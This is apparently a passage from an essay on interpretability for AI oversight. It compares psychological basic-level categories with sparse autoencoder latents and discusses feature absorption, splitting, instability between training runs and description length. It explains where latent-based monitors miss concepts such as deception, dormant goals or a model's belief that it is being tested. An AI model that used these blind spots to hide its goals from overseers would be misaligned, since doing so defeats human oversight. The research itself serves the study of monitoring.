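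These answers show only which inferences people trust. The enzymes and diseases were invented, so nobody could check whether the inferences were right. An overseer needs a category that predicts how a model will behave in new cases. People may find a category easy to name, or feel confident generalising from it, even if it doesn't predict the model's behaviour.

The choice of test can also affect which level looks basic, or whether any does. In *Expertise Effects on the Biological Basic Level*, Proffitt (1997) repeated Rosch's masked-picture task with tree experts, bird-watchers and students. For man-made objects, the results largely matched Rosch's. For plants and animals, no level met the criteria for being basic.

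People with similar amounts of knowledge can also reason differently if they have different jobs. Coley and colleagues gave tree experts from the Chicago area problems about two new diseases. In one problem, the first disease affects the eastern white pine and the weeping willow, the second affects two kinds of birch, and the expert has to say which is likely to affect more other kinds of tree. A pine and a willow have less in common than two birches, so a disease that affects both might seem more likely to affect trees in general. Taxonomists chose the more varied pair 86% of the time, landscapers 71%, and park maintenance workers only 27%. The maintenance workers often argued that birches fall ill easily and grow all over the city, which gives a birch disease more chances to spread.

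The Itzaj reasoned about mammals much as the maintenance workers did about trees. They chose the more varied pair 35% of the time, compared with 96% for students at the University of Michigan. They often grouped animals by habitat, putting monkeys with other climbing mammals, while the students grouped them mostly by size. A category such as *climbing mammals* is hard to place on a scale from general to specific because it cuts across the usual taxonomy. A new job may therefore need a different way of dividing things up, which an overseer couldn't get by moving up or down a level.

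### Categories made for a purpose

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou showed in the 1980s that people make up new categories when they need them for a goal. For example, children, pets and family heirlooms seem to have little in common, but they all belong to the category of things to save from a burning house. Barsalou called such categories *goal-derived*. Some are so useful that they have their own word, such as *food* or *payment*.

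Category utility gives low scores to categories built around a particular goal. In the made-up taxonomy of furniture and vehicles, suppose someone moving abroad wants to sell the kitchen tables and the sports cars. These make up a quarter of all the objects, the same share as chairs. Of the 22 attributes, ten each have a probability of one half among the things to sell and the rest are absent, so the utility is ¼ × (10 × ¼ − 1.375), or 0.28, compared with 0.78 for chairs. Adding "for sale" as an attribute raises the score only to 0.52, because a category needs to predict many attributes to score well and the seller cares about just this one.

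Much of what an overseer looks for is goal-derived in this sense. Help with biological weapons might include laboratory advice, a list of suppliers and a plan for avoiding inspections, which have little in common except the harm they could do. Barsalou found that the best examples of a goal-derived category are the ones closest to an ideal, even if they are unlike the other members. The ideal diet food has no calories, although hardly any food has none. Similarly, the request an overseer most needs to catch is the most dangerous one, which may not resemble the usual requests.

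Psychologists repeated Rosch's tests with routine social events, which are closer to deception than objects like chairs are. They found a basic level, but it was less sharp and less stable than for objects. People listed many more actions for middle-level events than for the broadest ones, and they mostly used middle-level names. However, the broadest categories were the most distinct from one another, which is not the case for objects. The preferred level for events also varies between cultures. *Specificity at the basic level in event taxonomies* describes Maniq, a language of southern Thailand whose basic verbs for eating and drinking are highly specific. Everyone eats and drinks, so the importance of these activities alone can't explain why the verbs are so specific.

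Experts may also organise abstract categories differently from categories of objects. Tanaka and Taylor suggest this when discussing an earlier study by Gregory Murphy and Jack Wright, in which expert clinical psychologists had less distinct categories than undergraduates and child counsellors did. If they are right, an experienced auditor might see more overlap between kinds of deception than a beginner does, even though an experienced bird-watcher sees sharper differences between species.

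None of these experiments covered deception or a model's awareness that it is being tested. The strong evidence for a basic level is about concrete objects. Researchers can't apply the shape and movement tests of Rosch and colleagues to deception, but they could adapt the naming test by showing people examples of misconduct and recording whether they say "lying" more readily than "dishonesty" or "a white lie". English speakers may well prefer "lying", which is short and common. But given the results on oaks and trees, that preference would be weak evidence that *lying* is the best category for predicting what a model will do next.

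### From concepts to propositions

A model can also have the concept of a test without being aware that it is in one. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people can't understand an AI system just by knowing which concepts are active in it. They also need to know its *propositional attitudes*. A propositional attitude is a relation to a proposition (what a sentence expresses), such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be.

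Chalmers's argument has two steps. First, the same concepts can make up different propositions. If *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Second, a system can have different attitudes to the same proposition. A system that believes a war has started will act differently from one that has a war as its goal. The argument doesn't assume that AI systems have minds, because Chalmers uses "attitude" broadly enough to include a thermostat, which represents the current temperature and has a target. As a long-term aim, he proposes "thought logging", a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes.

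If Chalmers is right, a finer or coarser dictionary would not by itself solve the problem. Suppose a dictionary has latents for *test*, *test of an AI system* and *test of an AI system for deception*, and all three are active. The model may believe it is in such a test, or it may be summarising an article about one or working out what it would do if it were in one. Even the narrowest latent does not distinguish between these possibilities.

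One reply is to add latents for the missing parts, such as negation. But the instructions "help the user, don't deceive the user" and "deceive the user, don't help the user" could both activate latents for *help*, *deceive*, *user* and *not*, so a plain list of active latents would be the same for each. An overseer could recover some of the structure by looking at which tokens activate each latent. That works when the structure is in the text, but not for a goal the model never writes down, because that goal has no word order.

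Another reply is to give every combination its own latent. With 1,000 actions and 1,000 things to act on, there are a million combinations. Negation doubles the number, and distinguishing beliefs, goals and suppositions brings it to six million. People avoid this problem in language by combining words into sentences. But a few combinations, such as the belief that the current conversation is a test, may be important enough to justify their own latents. It is an empirical question whether models represent such beliefs in a form that a single latent can capture.

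Chalmers also distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment from those that are dormant. He suggests that a neural network's activations encode the active ones and its weights encode the dormant ones. An SAE decomposes only activations, so it won't find a goal that is dormant on a particular input, however large its dictionary.

Some oversight doesn't require identifying attitudes such as belief and desire. A filter that sends every conversation about nerve agents to a human reviewer only has to detect the concept, because the reviewer can work out who wants what. Chalmers's argument matters most when an overseer wants to know what the model itself is trying to do. Even then, the everyday notions of belief and desire may not be the right ones to look for, since Chalmers expects that researchers may have to replace them with more precise categories.

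### A standard for learned features

The level people prefer is only a first guess at the level an overseer needs. The right level depends on the task, and a single investigation may need more than one. An overseer might notice a problem through a broad latent for dishonesty, then use narrower latents to tell whether the model invented a source or hid a failed test. The right level also depends on the audience. Chalmers separates explanations for ordinary people, such as a patient who wants to understand a diagnosis, from explanations for researchers, who can use technical terms.

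An overseer may therefore need latents at several levels and a way to move between them. The overseer would have to know which narrow latents belong under which broad one, such as "robin" under "bird", and be able to assemble categories that cut across this taxonomy, such as everything that would help someone build a weapon. A dictionary whose latents all matched the basic level would be easy to read but could still fail to meet these needs.

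## Does sparse training reward the human level?

An overseer who needs latents at several levels has to work with whatever levels training produces. Category utility, a measure from psychology, is often highest at the basic level. An SAE minimises a different but closely related quantity, and the difference explains why training doesn't particularly favour stopping at basic-level concepts such as *chair* or *bird*.

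### Prediction and reconstruction

Category utility rewards accurate guesses about an object's attributes, and the SAE loss rewards accurate reconstruction of the activation. Both give more weight to common things, category utility through P(c) and the SAE loss by averaging over inputs. But a narrow category has low utility because it covers few objects, whereas the SAE loss penalizes the number or total size of the latents active on each input, not the number of latents in the dictionary.

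The made-up taxonomy of eight kinds of furniture and vehicle shows what follows from this. Each object is a list of 22 numbers, 1 for each attribute it has and 0 for each it lacks. An SAE with no offset reconstructs these lists using one active latent per object. The best reconstruction is the average of all the objects that share a latent. With two latents, one for furniture and one for vehicles, the reconstruction of a kitchen chair has the correct value for the attribute that all furniture shares, 1/2 for each of the six attributes that belong only to chairs or only to tables, and 1/4 for each of the four that belong to a single kind of furniture. The squared error is 1.5 + 0.75 = 2.25.

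| Latents | Each latent covers | Squared error per object | Error removed, divided by number of latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | everything | 3.625 | 0 |
| 2 | furniture or vehicles | 2.25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | one basic category | 0.5 | **0.78** |
| 8 | one kind | 0 | 0.45 |

The last column reproduces the category utilities of furniture, chairs and kitchen chairs. *Reinterpreting the Category Utility Function* (Mirkin, 2001) explains why, by showing that category utility measures the variance in the data that a grouping explains. K-means, a standard method for sorting data into a fixed number of groups, optimises the same quantity. An SAE with one active latent does nearly the same job as k-means, so it maximises the *sum* of its latents' utilities. That sum keeps growing as latents are added, from 1.375 to 3.125 to 3.625. Their average peaks in the middle, but the SAE loss does not use the average.

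The loss therefore has no minimum at the basic level; it only falls more slowly beyond it. Going from two latents to four reduces the error by 0.875 per added latent, while going from four to eight reduces it by 0.125 per added latent. A researcher who chose four latents because of this slowdown would get chairs, tables, cars and buses, but training does not set the dictionary size. With six latents, the best dictionary would split two of the basic categories and leave the other two whole, so its latents would be at mixed levels.

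Allowing more active latents doesn't make sparse training favor a dictionary that covers all three levels. A dictionary with a latent for every category at every level needs 14 latents, three of them active on each object. It rebuilds the objects perfectly, but the dictionary of eight does too, with only one active latent. The usual penalty on the sizes of the latents is also lower for the dictionary of eight. When every direction has length one, the penalty is 2.24 per object, compared with 3.73 for the dictionary of 14.

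In a real model, nobody supplies a list of attributes or the weights that Corter and Gluck wanted to add. An SAE implicitly weights features, because a feature that takes up more of the activation contributes more to the squared error. But those weights reflect how strongly the model represents each feature, which may have little to do with what an overseer cares about.

Broad latents can still win when an input contains several members of a category at once, such as a sentence that lists apples, bananas and pears. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, worked out when this happens. They assume that the model represents each fruit as a shared fruit direction of length one plus a part of its own with squared length α². If *k* fruits are present, separate latents rebuild the activation exactly and cost λ*k*, where λ is the price of one active latent. A single fruit latent costs only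 λ but leaves an error of α²*k*. The single latent is cheaper when

$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

For three fruits and α² = 0.5, the threshold is a penalty of 0.75 per active latent. For one fruit there is no threshold, and the specific latent gives the lower loss at any penalty, as in the taxonomy above. A mixed code, which uses the fruit latent and latents for some of the fruits, never has a lower loss than both alternatives. When the team trained Top-K SAEs on simulated data, the switch from specific to broad latents came within one active latent of the prediction in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, the dictionaries kept a broad latent together with specific ones, so the choice is less clear-cut in practice than in the formula.

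### How a specific latent takes cases from a general one

Even when a dictionary has a latent for a general concept, training that favors fewer active latents can keep that latent from activating on some examples of the concept. Suppose birds appear in 10% of inputs and robins in 2%, and the model represents a robin as a bird direction plus a robin direction. The obvious dictionary has one latent for each direction. The bird latent is active on 10% of inputs and the robin latent on 2%, for an average of 0.12 active latents per input.

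The dictionary can be made sparser if the robin latent's direction becomes the sum of the bird and robin directions, which lets the bird latent stay inactive on robins. The dictionary still reconstructs every input perfectly, and the average falls to 0.10. But an overseer who monitors the bird latent misses a fifth of all birds. The overseer can't detect this from the examples that activate the latent, because all of them are about birds.

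This is feature absorption. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named it and proved that it lowers the loss. (*HiPACE* uses the same word for the opposite outcome, in which a general latent replaces the specific ones.) In the proof, a number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption. The encoder of the bird latent subtracts δ times the robin direction, and the robin latent's direction gains δ times the bird direction. On a robin, the bird latent then has a strength of 1 − δ and the robin latent a strength of 1. The missing part of the bird direction comes from the robin latent, so the reconstruction is perfect for every δ. With the frequencies above, the average total strength of the two latents is

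$$0.08 + 0.02\,(2-\delta) = 0.12 - 0.02\,\delta$$

Each step towards full absorption therefore lowers the penalty. The proof allows the robin latent's direction to be longer than one, which most SAEs don't. With the length fixed at one, the robin latent needs a strength of √2 at full absorption, and the total penalty is 0.108, which is still lower than without absorption.

Absorption reduces the average number of active latents by the frequency of the specific case, so absorbing robins reduces it more than absorbing kiwis, which are rarer. If common birds are also the typical ones, a bird latent would tend to lose its most typical examples first, whereas people hesitate over atypical ones such as penguins. If every species had its own latent, the bird latent would have no cases left.

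The proof covers only one family of solutions, so it doesn't establish that training will find them. To test that, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on artificial activations built from four features. One feature was present on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four exactly. When one of the rarer features could occur only together with the common one, the latent for the common feature stopped activating on inputs that contained both. A Top-K SAE, which limits how many latents can be active at once, behaved the same way on a slightly larger problem, since absorption leaves room for another active latent.

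### Absorption in language models

A test on a real model needs a concept with an indisputable correct answer, so Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few words with their first letters, then asked it for the first letter of another word. To find out what information could be read from the model's activations, they trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, on labelled examples of them. They compared the probe with latents from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, in dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

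One latent looked like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It was inactive on the word "short", although the model could spell the word and the probe classified it correctly. A latent for "short" in its various forms was active instead. Its direction had a similarity of only 0.12 to the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it was active about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching it off sharply reduced the model's preference for the right letter. This had no significant effect when the researchers first removed the part of the latent that pointed in the "starts with S" direction, so the latent for "short" was carrying the spelling information that the main latent had missed.

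To measure how often this happens, the researchers first set aside harmless splitting. If one latent covers capital L and another covers lowercase l, they count the two together as the detector for L. Then they look for words on which the whole detector is inactive but the probe is right. They count such a word as absorbed if one other latent points at least slightly in the probe's direction (a similarity above 0.025) and switching it off does clearly more damage than switching off any other. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly.

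Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE tested. These included hundreds from Gemma Scope and smaller sets trained for the study on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B, small open models from Meta and Alibaba. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in sparser ones. The measure is conservative because it excludes cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the letter latent is only weakened.

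Adjusting the sparsity doesn't solve the problem. Dictionaries with a low L0 had letter latents with high precision and low recall, and those with a high L0 had the reverse. The best average F1 came at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, but no SAE matched the probe. The best L0 also differed between letters. A rare letter such as *z* did best in the sparsest dictionaries, while others did best at an L0 of 30 to 50. A dictionary has one average sparsity for all its concepts, so it can't be set to the best level for each one.

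In one Top-K dictionary of about 4,000 latents with an L0 of 40, Zhang and colleagues found that the latent for *s* missed 682 words or word pieces that begin with *s*. On 306 of them, a latent for the fragment "st" was active instead. The rest of the absorption was spread over latents for particular words or stems, each accounting for about 1% of a letter latent's misses.

These results also challenge the account of absorption as a specific concept taking over cases from a general one. The "st" latent was also active on "estanding", which doesn't begin with *s*. Almost none of the absorbing latents (0.01%) had a part-to-whole relationship with the letter latent, and about half of the tokens that activated them began with some other letter. The human labels form a hierarchy, since every word beginning with "st" also begins with *s*, but the latents only overlapped. This weakens the toy model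 as a description of what SAEs learn, though the letter latent still fails to activate on some words that begin with its letter.

In the Top-K dictionaries, the letter latent usually had a positive score on the words it missed, but it was cut off because other latents scored higher. An overseer who read the scores before the cut-off might recover many of the missed cases, but would also get more false alarms. The rates for spelling are weak evidence of how often absorption affects concepts such as deception. However, the argument about the loss applies to any general concept that is present whenever a specific one is, as weapons are with nerve agents and birds are with robins.

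### Charging for the length of the description

If the SAE loss favours narrow latents because a larger dictionary costs nothing, an obvious remedy is to charge for dictionary size. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose to do this by treating an SAE as a code. Imagine sending an activation to someone who already has the decoder. The message has to say which latents are active and how strongly. With *D* latents in the dictionary and *B* bits for each strength, its length is at most about

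$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

A sparser code has fewer latents to report, but it usually needs a larger dictionary to reach the same accuracy, and then each report takes more bits. An intermediate level of sparsity can therefore give the shortest message. For a published SAE on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, L0 is 65, *D* is 25,000 and *B* is 7, which gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 numbers of the activation directly takes 5,376 bits. The sparse extreme, a dictionary with a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, takes about 2,006 bits. The paper gives 13,993 because it multiplies the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them, as the formula requires. The SAE still has the shortest message, but its advantage over the sparse extreme is much smaller than the paper reports, and it loses some information, which the other two codes do not.

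Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the idea on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of many widths and sparsities, kept those with the same reconstruction error, and compared their description lengths. The widest dictionaries had latents that resembled whole digits, and the narrowest had latents for dots and small fragments. A dictionary of intermediate width had the shortest description length, and its latents resembled pen strokes that several digits share.

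This is the best evidence that penalising dictionary size can favour an intermediate level. But it favoured strokes, whereas a person would identify the handwritten images by digit. The result also comes from small images, not language model activations. And the method uses description length only to choose among SAEs already trained in the usual way. The paper leaves adding description length to the training loss for future work.

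Doubling the dictionary also lengthens the message only slightly, by one bit per active latent. In the taxonomy of furniture and vehicles, with seven bits for each strength, a dictionary of two latents gives a message of 8 bits, four give 9 and eight give 10. A dictionary that holds all three levels has 14 latents, and its message would take about 32 bits. The shortest message always comes from the broadest latents that are accurate enough, which means eight latents if the reconstruction must be perfect and four if an error of 0.5 is acceptable. The person who sets the tolerance therefore sets the level, much as β does in the theory of colour naming.

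Description length does discourage some needless latents. Suppose French text and legal text each make up 10% of inputs and occur independently, so 1% of inputs are both. Adding a third latent for French legal text, and keeping the other two inactive on it, lowers the average number of active latents from 0.20 to 0.19, so a sparsity penalty favours the addition. But the third latent lengthens the message from 0.938 to 0.954 bits per input, counting only the bits needed to specify which latents are active. If half of all French text were legal, it would shorten the message to 0.859 bits. Under description length, a combination gets its own latent only if it is common enough, which is closer to how category utility treats narrow categories.

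It is less help against absorption. These are the costs of three codes for birds and robins, again counting only which latents are active:

| Code | Average active latents | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|
| "Bird" and "robin", reported separately | 0.12 | 0.610 |
| "Bird except robin" and "robin" | 0.10 | 0.544 |
| "Bird", then "robin" only if "bird" is active | 0.12 | 0.541 |

In an ordinary SAE, which reports each latent separately, the code with absorption gives the shorter message. The third code, which keeps a complete bird latent, is the shortest of all, and Ayonrinde and colleagues show that this holds for any such pair. However, this code requires an SAE built around the hierarchy. It is also no longer the shortest if every active latent needs seven more bits to encode its strength, since it then takes 1.38 bits per input, compared with 1.24 for the code with absorption.

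### What shape a concept must have

The argument so far has assumed that a latent can cover any set of inputs that would lower the loss, but an SAE's encoder is too simple for that. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each SAE design can pick out only regions of a certain shape, so it works well only if the model's concepts have that shape.

A latent in a ReLU SAE is active when a weighted sum of the activation's numbers is above a threshold, so it covers everything on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU SAEs, the type used in Gemma Scope, also set small positive values to zero, but their latents still have flat boundaries. Both designs assume that a flat boundary can separate each concept from all the others. A Top-K SAE keeps only a fixed number of the largest latents for each input, so each latent covers a set of wedges around the origin. This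 design assumes that concepts lie at different angles. It also gives every input the same number of active latents, as if all concepts were equally complex.

Models break these assumptions. Some concepts differ in the size of the activation rather than its direction. The days of the week form a circle, which needs two dimensions, while a distinction such as true versus false may need only one. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), an article on the same work, reports tests on artificial clusters of points. ReLU and JumpReLU latents had low F1 scores for a cluster that no flat boundary could separate from the rest. Top-K SAEs reconstructed a cluster poorly if it had more dimensions than the number of latents allowed to be active.

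Flat boundaries are a particular problem for a category surrounded by its neighbours, as a middle-level category may be. In an artificial example from Zhang and colleagues, the best single ReLU latent identified such a category with an F1 of 0.41, and requiring seven latents to be active together raised the F1 to 0.89. The dictionary's latents could together identify the concept, but an overseer looking at one latent at a time would not have found it.

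Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative called SpaDE. Each of its latents has a prototype, a point in the space of activations, and responds according to how close an activation is to that point compared with the other prototypes. This is closer to the psychologists' account of typicality. The number of active latents can also vary from input to input. SpaDE matched concepts better than the standard designs on the artificial clusters, on a small language model trained on formal languages, and on images from ten classes. In pictures of English springer spaniels, for example, it had separate latents for the neck, paws, eyes, ears and snout. The team has not shown the same advantage on a large language model.

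Whether a dictionary's latents represent directions or points can change the level of concept they capture. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes both options for concepts that form a continuous shape, such as a circle. A dictionary of directions can cover the circle of weekdays with a few latents that together span its plane, and none of them has to stand for a day. A dictionary of points places landmarks around the circle, one of which might well be Tuesday. If an overseer finds no latent for Tuesday in a dictionary of directions, the model may still distinguish Tuesday from Wednesday.

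## Do features get finer without end as dictionaries grow?

The SAE loss has no penalty for dictionary size, so a larger dictionary can use its extra latents for narrower and narrower categories, a pattern called feature splitting. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a code that turns computer files into strings of letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, three latents replaced it: one for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for passages that encode ordinary text. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found a San Francisco latent in one of their smaller dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, and latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, Alcatraz and the Presidio in the largest. They also found latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller dictionary lacked.

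An overseer could cope with splits like these, because each piece makes sense. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) found a split whose pieces don't make sense. They studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". To answer "Mary", the model keeps track of which name came first, an attribute with only two values. The researchers averaged the activations for each value to get one direction per value. Swapping one direction for the other had the intended effect on the model's answer more than 80% of the time.

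SAEs trained on activations from the same task did not find these two directions. In one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens), they repeatedly split the attribute into ten or more latents. Each latent was active on a small group of sentences, the groups hardly overlapped, and none of the latents had a clear meaning. SAEs with different random starting points or different training sentences produced latents that resembled one another more than they would by chance, so the split wasn't just an accident of training.

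Makelov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial activations that formed two round clouds of points. A dictionary with many randomly placed latents reached a lower loss than the seemingly ideal dictionary with one latent per cloud, whatever the weight on sparsity and however much data there was. The points within each cloud vary in every direction, and extra latents can reconstruct some of that variation. So splitting can lower the loss even when there are no subcategories to find.

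### New information and restated information

Bricken and colleagues suggested that a large enough dictionary might contain the model's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

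To test completeness, the researchers added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, a method they call *stitching*. Adding a latent improves the reconstruction if the smaller SAE lacks the information that the latent carries. If the smaller SAE already has that information, the reconstruction includes it twice and gets worse. The researchers could usually predict the outcome from the latent's direction. In SAEs for GPT-2 Small, a latent tended to help if its cosine similarity to every direction in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) They call latents below this threshold *novel* and the rest *reconstruction latents*.

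Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 were novel compared with an SAE of half the size. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure", and the closest direction in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. When this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than usual, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%, about half of the improvement from switching to the larger SAE. The rest of the improvement has to come from representing more precisely what the smaller SAE already captured.

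The researchers then replaced groups of old latents with the reconstruction latents that resembled them. By alternating the two steps, they could move gradually from 768 latents to 12,288, with the error falling on average at each step. Larger dictionaries therefore add missing concepts and also divide existing ones.

Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, which simple splitting wouldn't produce. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The larger dictionary is sparser, but it no longer has a latent for *blue*.

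They looked for such composites by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, so each training example was a latent instead of an activation. This *meta-SAE* had 2,304 latents to describe the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE, and used an average of four latents per direction. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. It broke down a latent for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. A language model given only the descriptions of the parts picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an SAE, similar in size to the meta-SAE, that was trained directly on GPT-2's activations. A large dictionary's narrow latents can thus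 be partly described as combinations of a small dictionary's broad ones.

The description is far from complete, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. "Famous German-born scientist" also describes Max Born. Whatever distinguishes Einstein from Born may lie in the other 45%, in which case the Einstein latent contains information that its parts lack.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a unique and complete set of atomic units, and that researchers should choose the size that suits their task. They acknowledge that they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. Their GPT-2 dictionaries also grew from 768 to 98,304 latents, while the average number active on each input (L0) stayed between 35 and 44. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if the number of active latents grew too.

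### Training the same dictionary twice

If SAEs find units that are really in the model, two SAEs of the same size should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the random seed for the starting weights. They paired latents across the two SAEs to maximize total similarity, once by encoder and once by decoder. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

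SAEs with about 32,000 latents for Pythia 160M shared 42% of their latents across random seeds, while SAEs with 131,000 latents for the much larger Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Among nine Pythia SAEs trained from different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unshared latents were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. An auditor who trained only one dictionary could therefore miss a meaningful latent. Overlap between seeds fell as dictionaries grew and as more latents were active on each input, and it rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE as one useful way of dividing up the activations, not a list of the features the model uses.

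In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 Top-K SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on a middle layer of GPT-2 to see which latents reappear from run to run. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a similar direction. On average, about 75% did. This is higher than in the earlier study partly because only the decoder direction had to match. About half of the latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about a tenth were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

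The stable latents looked more like concepts. The word "substring" appeared in the automatic labels of 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in the labels of 4% of unstable latents and 32% of stable ones. Removing unstable latents also harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents. So a figure such as "30% shared" may exaggerate the problem for an overseer, because the latents that change between runs are often the least important.

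Unstable latents still reflect something real. Their individual directions differed between runs, but together they covered much the same region of activation space each time, just as different pairs of axes can describe positions on the same map equally well. In artificial data with 80 features that pointed in independent directions and 20 that all lay in one plane, SAEs with different seeds nearly always found the same directions for the 80, but agreed on a direction for the other 20 only about a quarter of the time. If a concept occupies a plane, as the days of the week do, an overseer can expect to find the plane again in a new dictionary but not the same latents.

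Stability also depends on the type of SAE. On GPT-2, 81% of latents were stable in an ordinary ReLU SAE, compared with 52% in a Top-K SAE with about as many active latents, but the ReLU SAE reconstructed the activations less accurately. Leask and colleagues used ReLU SAEs, which helps explain why they found close matches for 94% of latents in SAEs of equal size. ReLU SAEs may not be more stable on all models. For DINOv2, an image model from Meta, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports a consistency score of 0.88 for Top-K and 0.75 for ReLU when about 30 latents are active.

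### Narrow latents and the theory of meaning

Philosophers have long disputed whether word meanings have basic parts. In one view, the meaning of "king" consists of simpler meanings such as *male*, *royal* and *leader*. In another, called *holism*, a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words. Language models seem to support holism because they place words with similar meanings close together, but SAEs seem to support the first view, since they rebuild every activation from a fixed set of latents.

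In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) argues that latents are poor candidates for basic parts. Rebuilding something from pieces doesn't show that the pieces have meaning. If someone printed each English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten strips, many strips would be interchangeable, but no strip would be part of a word's meaning. Latents are also often too specific. A random sample from Gemma Scope included latents for sports injuries and their consequences, video compression standards, and aviation rules and pilots' credentials. For the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, only four latents in one small dictionary contributed noticeably, and most of the contribution came from a latent for forms of the verb "grow", which is hardly simpler than the word it is supposed to explain.

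Grindrod argues that larger dictionaries make the problem worse. A dictionary with tens of millions of latents has more units than the language has words, so there is no pressure for those units to be fundamental. Absorption and composites such as *blue square* move the dictionary further from basic parts. Grindrod therefore treats latents like extra words, which get their meaning from their neighbours as ordinary words do.

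This argument supports holism but doesn't prove it. It shows that the latents in current dictionaries don't look like basic parts, but better dictionaries could still find some. The sample was small and relied on automatic labels, which can be narrower than the latents they describe. If Grindrod is right, though, an overseer would learn more about a latent from its neighbours than from a label written for it alone. The argument depends heavily on the claim that latents move away from general units as dictionaries grow, and a theory from later in 2026 directly contradicts that claim.

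### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a language model has a single best set of features, and that dictionaries find more of it as they grow. They start from a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every activation is exactly a weighted sum of at most *K* directions from a list of *M*, with positive weights. They also assume that no combination of up to 2*K* directions comes close to cancelling out, so an activation determines which features are present. They call these features *atoms*.

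Their uniqueness theorem also requires data in which every set of *K* atoms occurs together, with strengths that vary independently enough that no simpler set of directions could describe them. Any dictionary that describes every activation exactly, and whose directions also don't cancel out, then needs at least *K* active latents on some inputs, however large it is. If it has fewer than *M* latents, it needs at least 2*K* on some inputs. If it matches the atoms in both size and number of active latents, it is the same dictionary.

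The coloured shapes seem to contradict this only because the example isn't rich. Nine composite latents describe every shape with one active latent instead of two, but no shape is both red and blue, and every blue square has exactly the same activation. If the strength of *blue* varied from pale to deep, and the strength of *square* varied separately with how regular the shape was, one latent for *blue square* could no longer reconstruct every case, because it can only scale both up or down together. Much of the disagreement depends on whether the features in the data come in fixed proportions, which lets composites use fewer active latents, or in varying proportions, which makes composites fail.

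No real dictionary is likely to be large enough to hold every atom, so the second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the *recovery principle*, covers dictionaries that are too small. Sort the atoms from most to least common, and let *p* be the share of inputs on which an atom is present. A dictionary of size *m* recovers atom *i* if

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

The sum is the total frequency of all the atoms beyond the *m* most common, and *C* is a constant that doesn't depend on dictionary size. Recovery means one latent points in nearly the same direction as the atom and is active on nearly the same inputs. A small dictionary therefore recovers the common atoms, and a larger one recovers those and some rarer ones.

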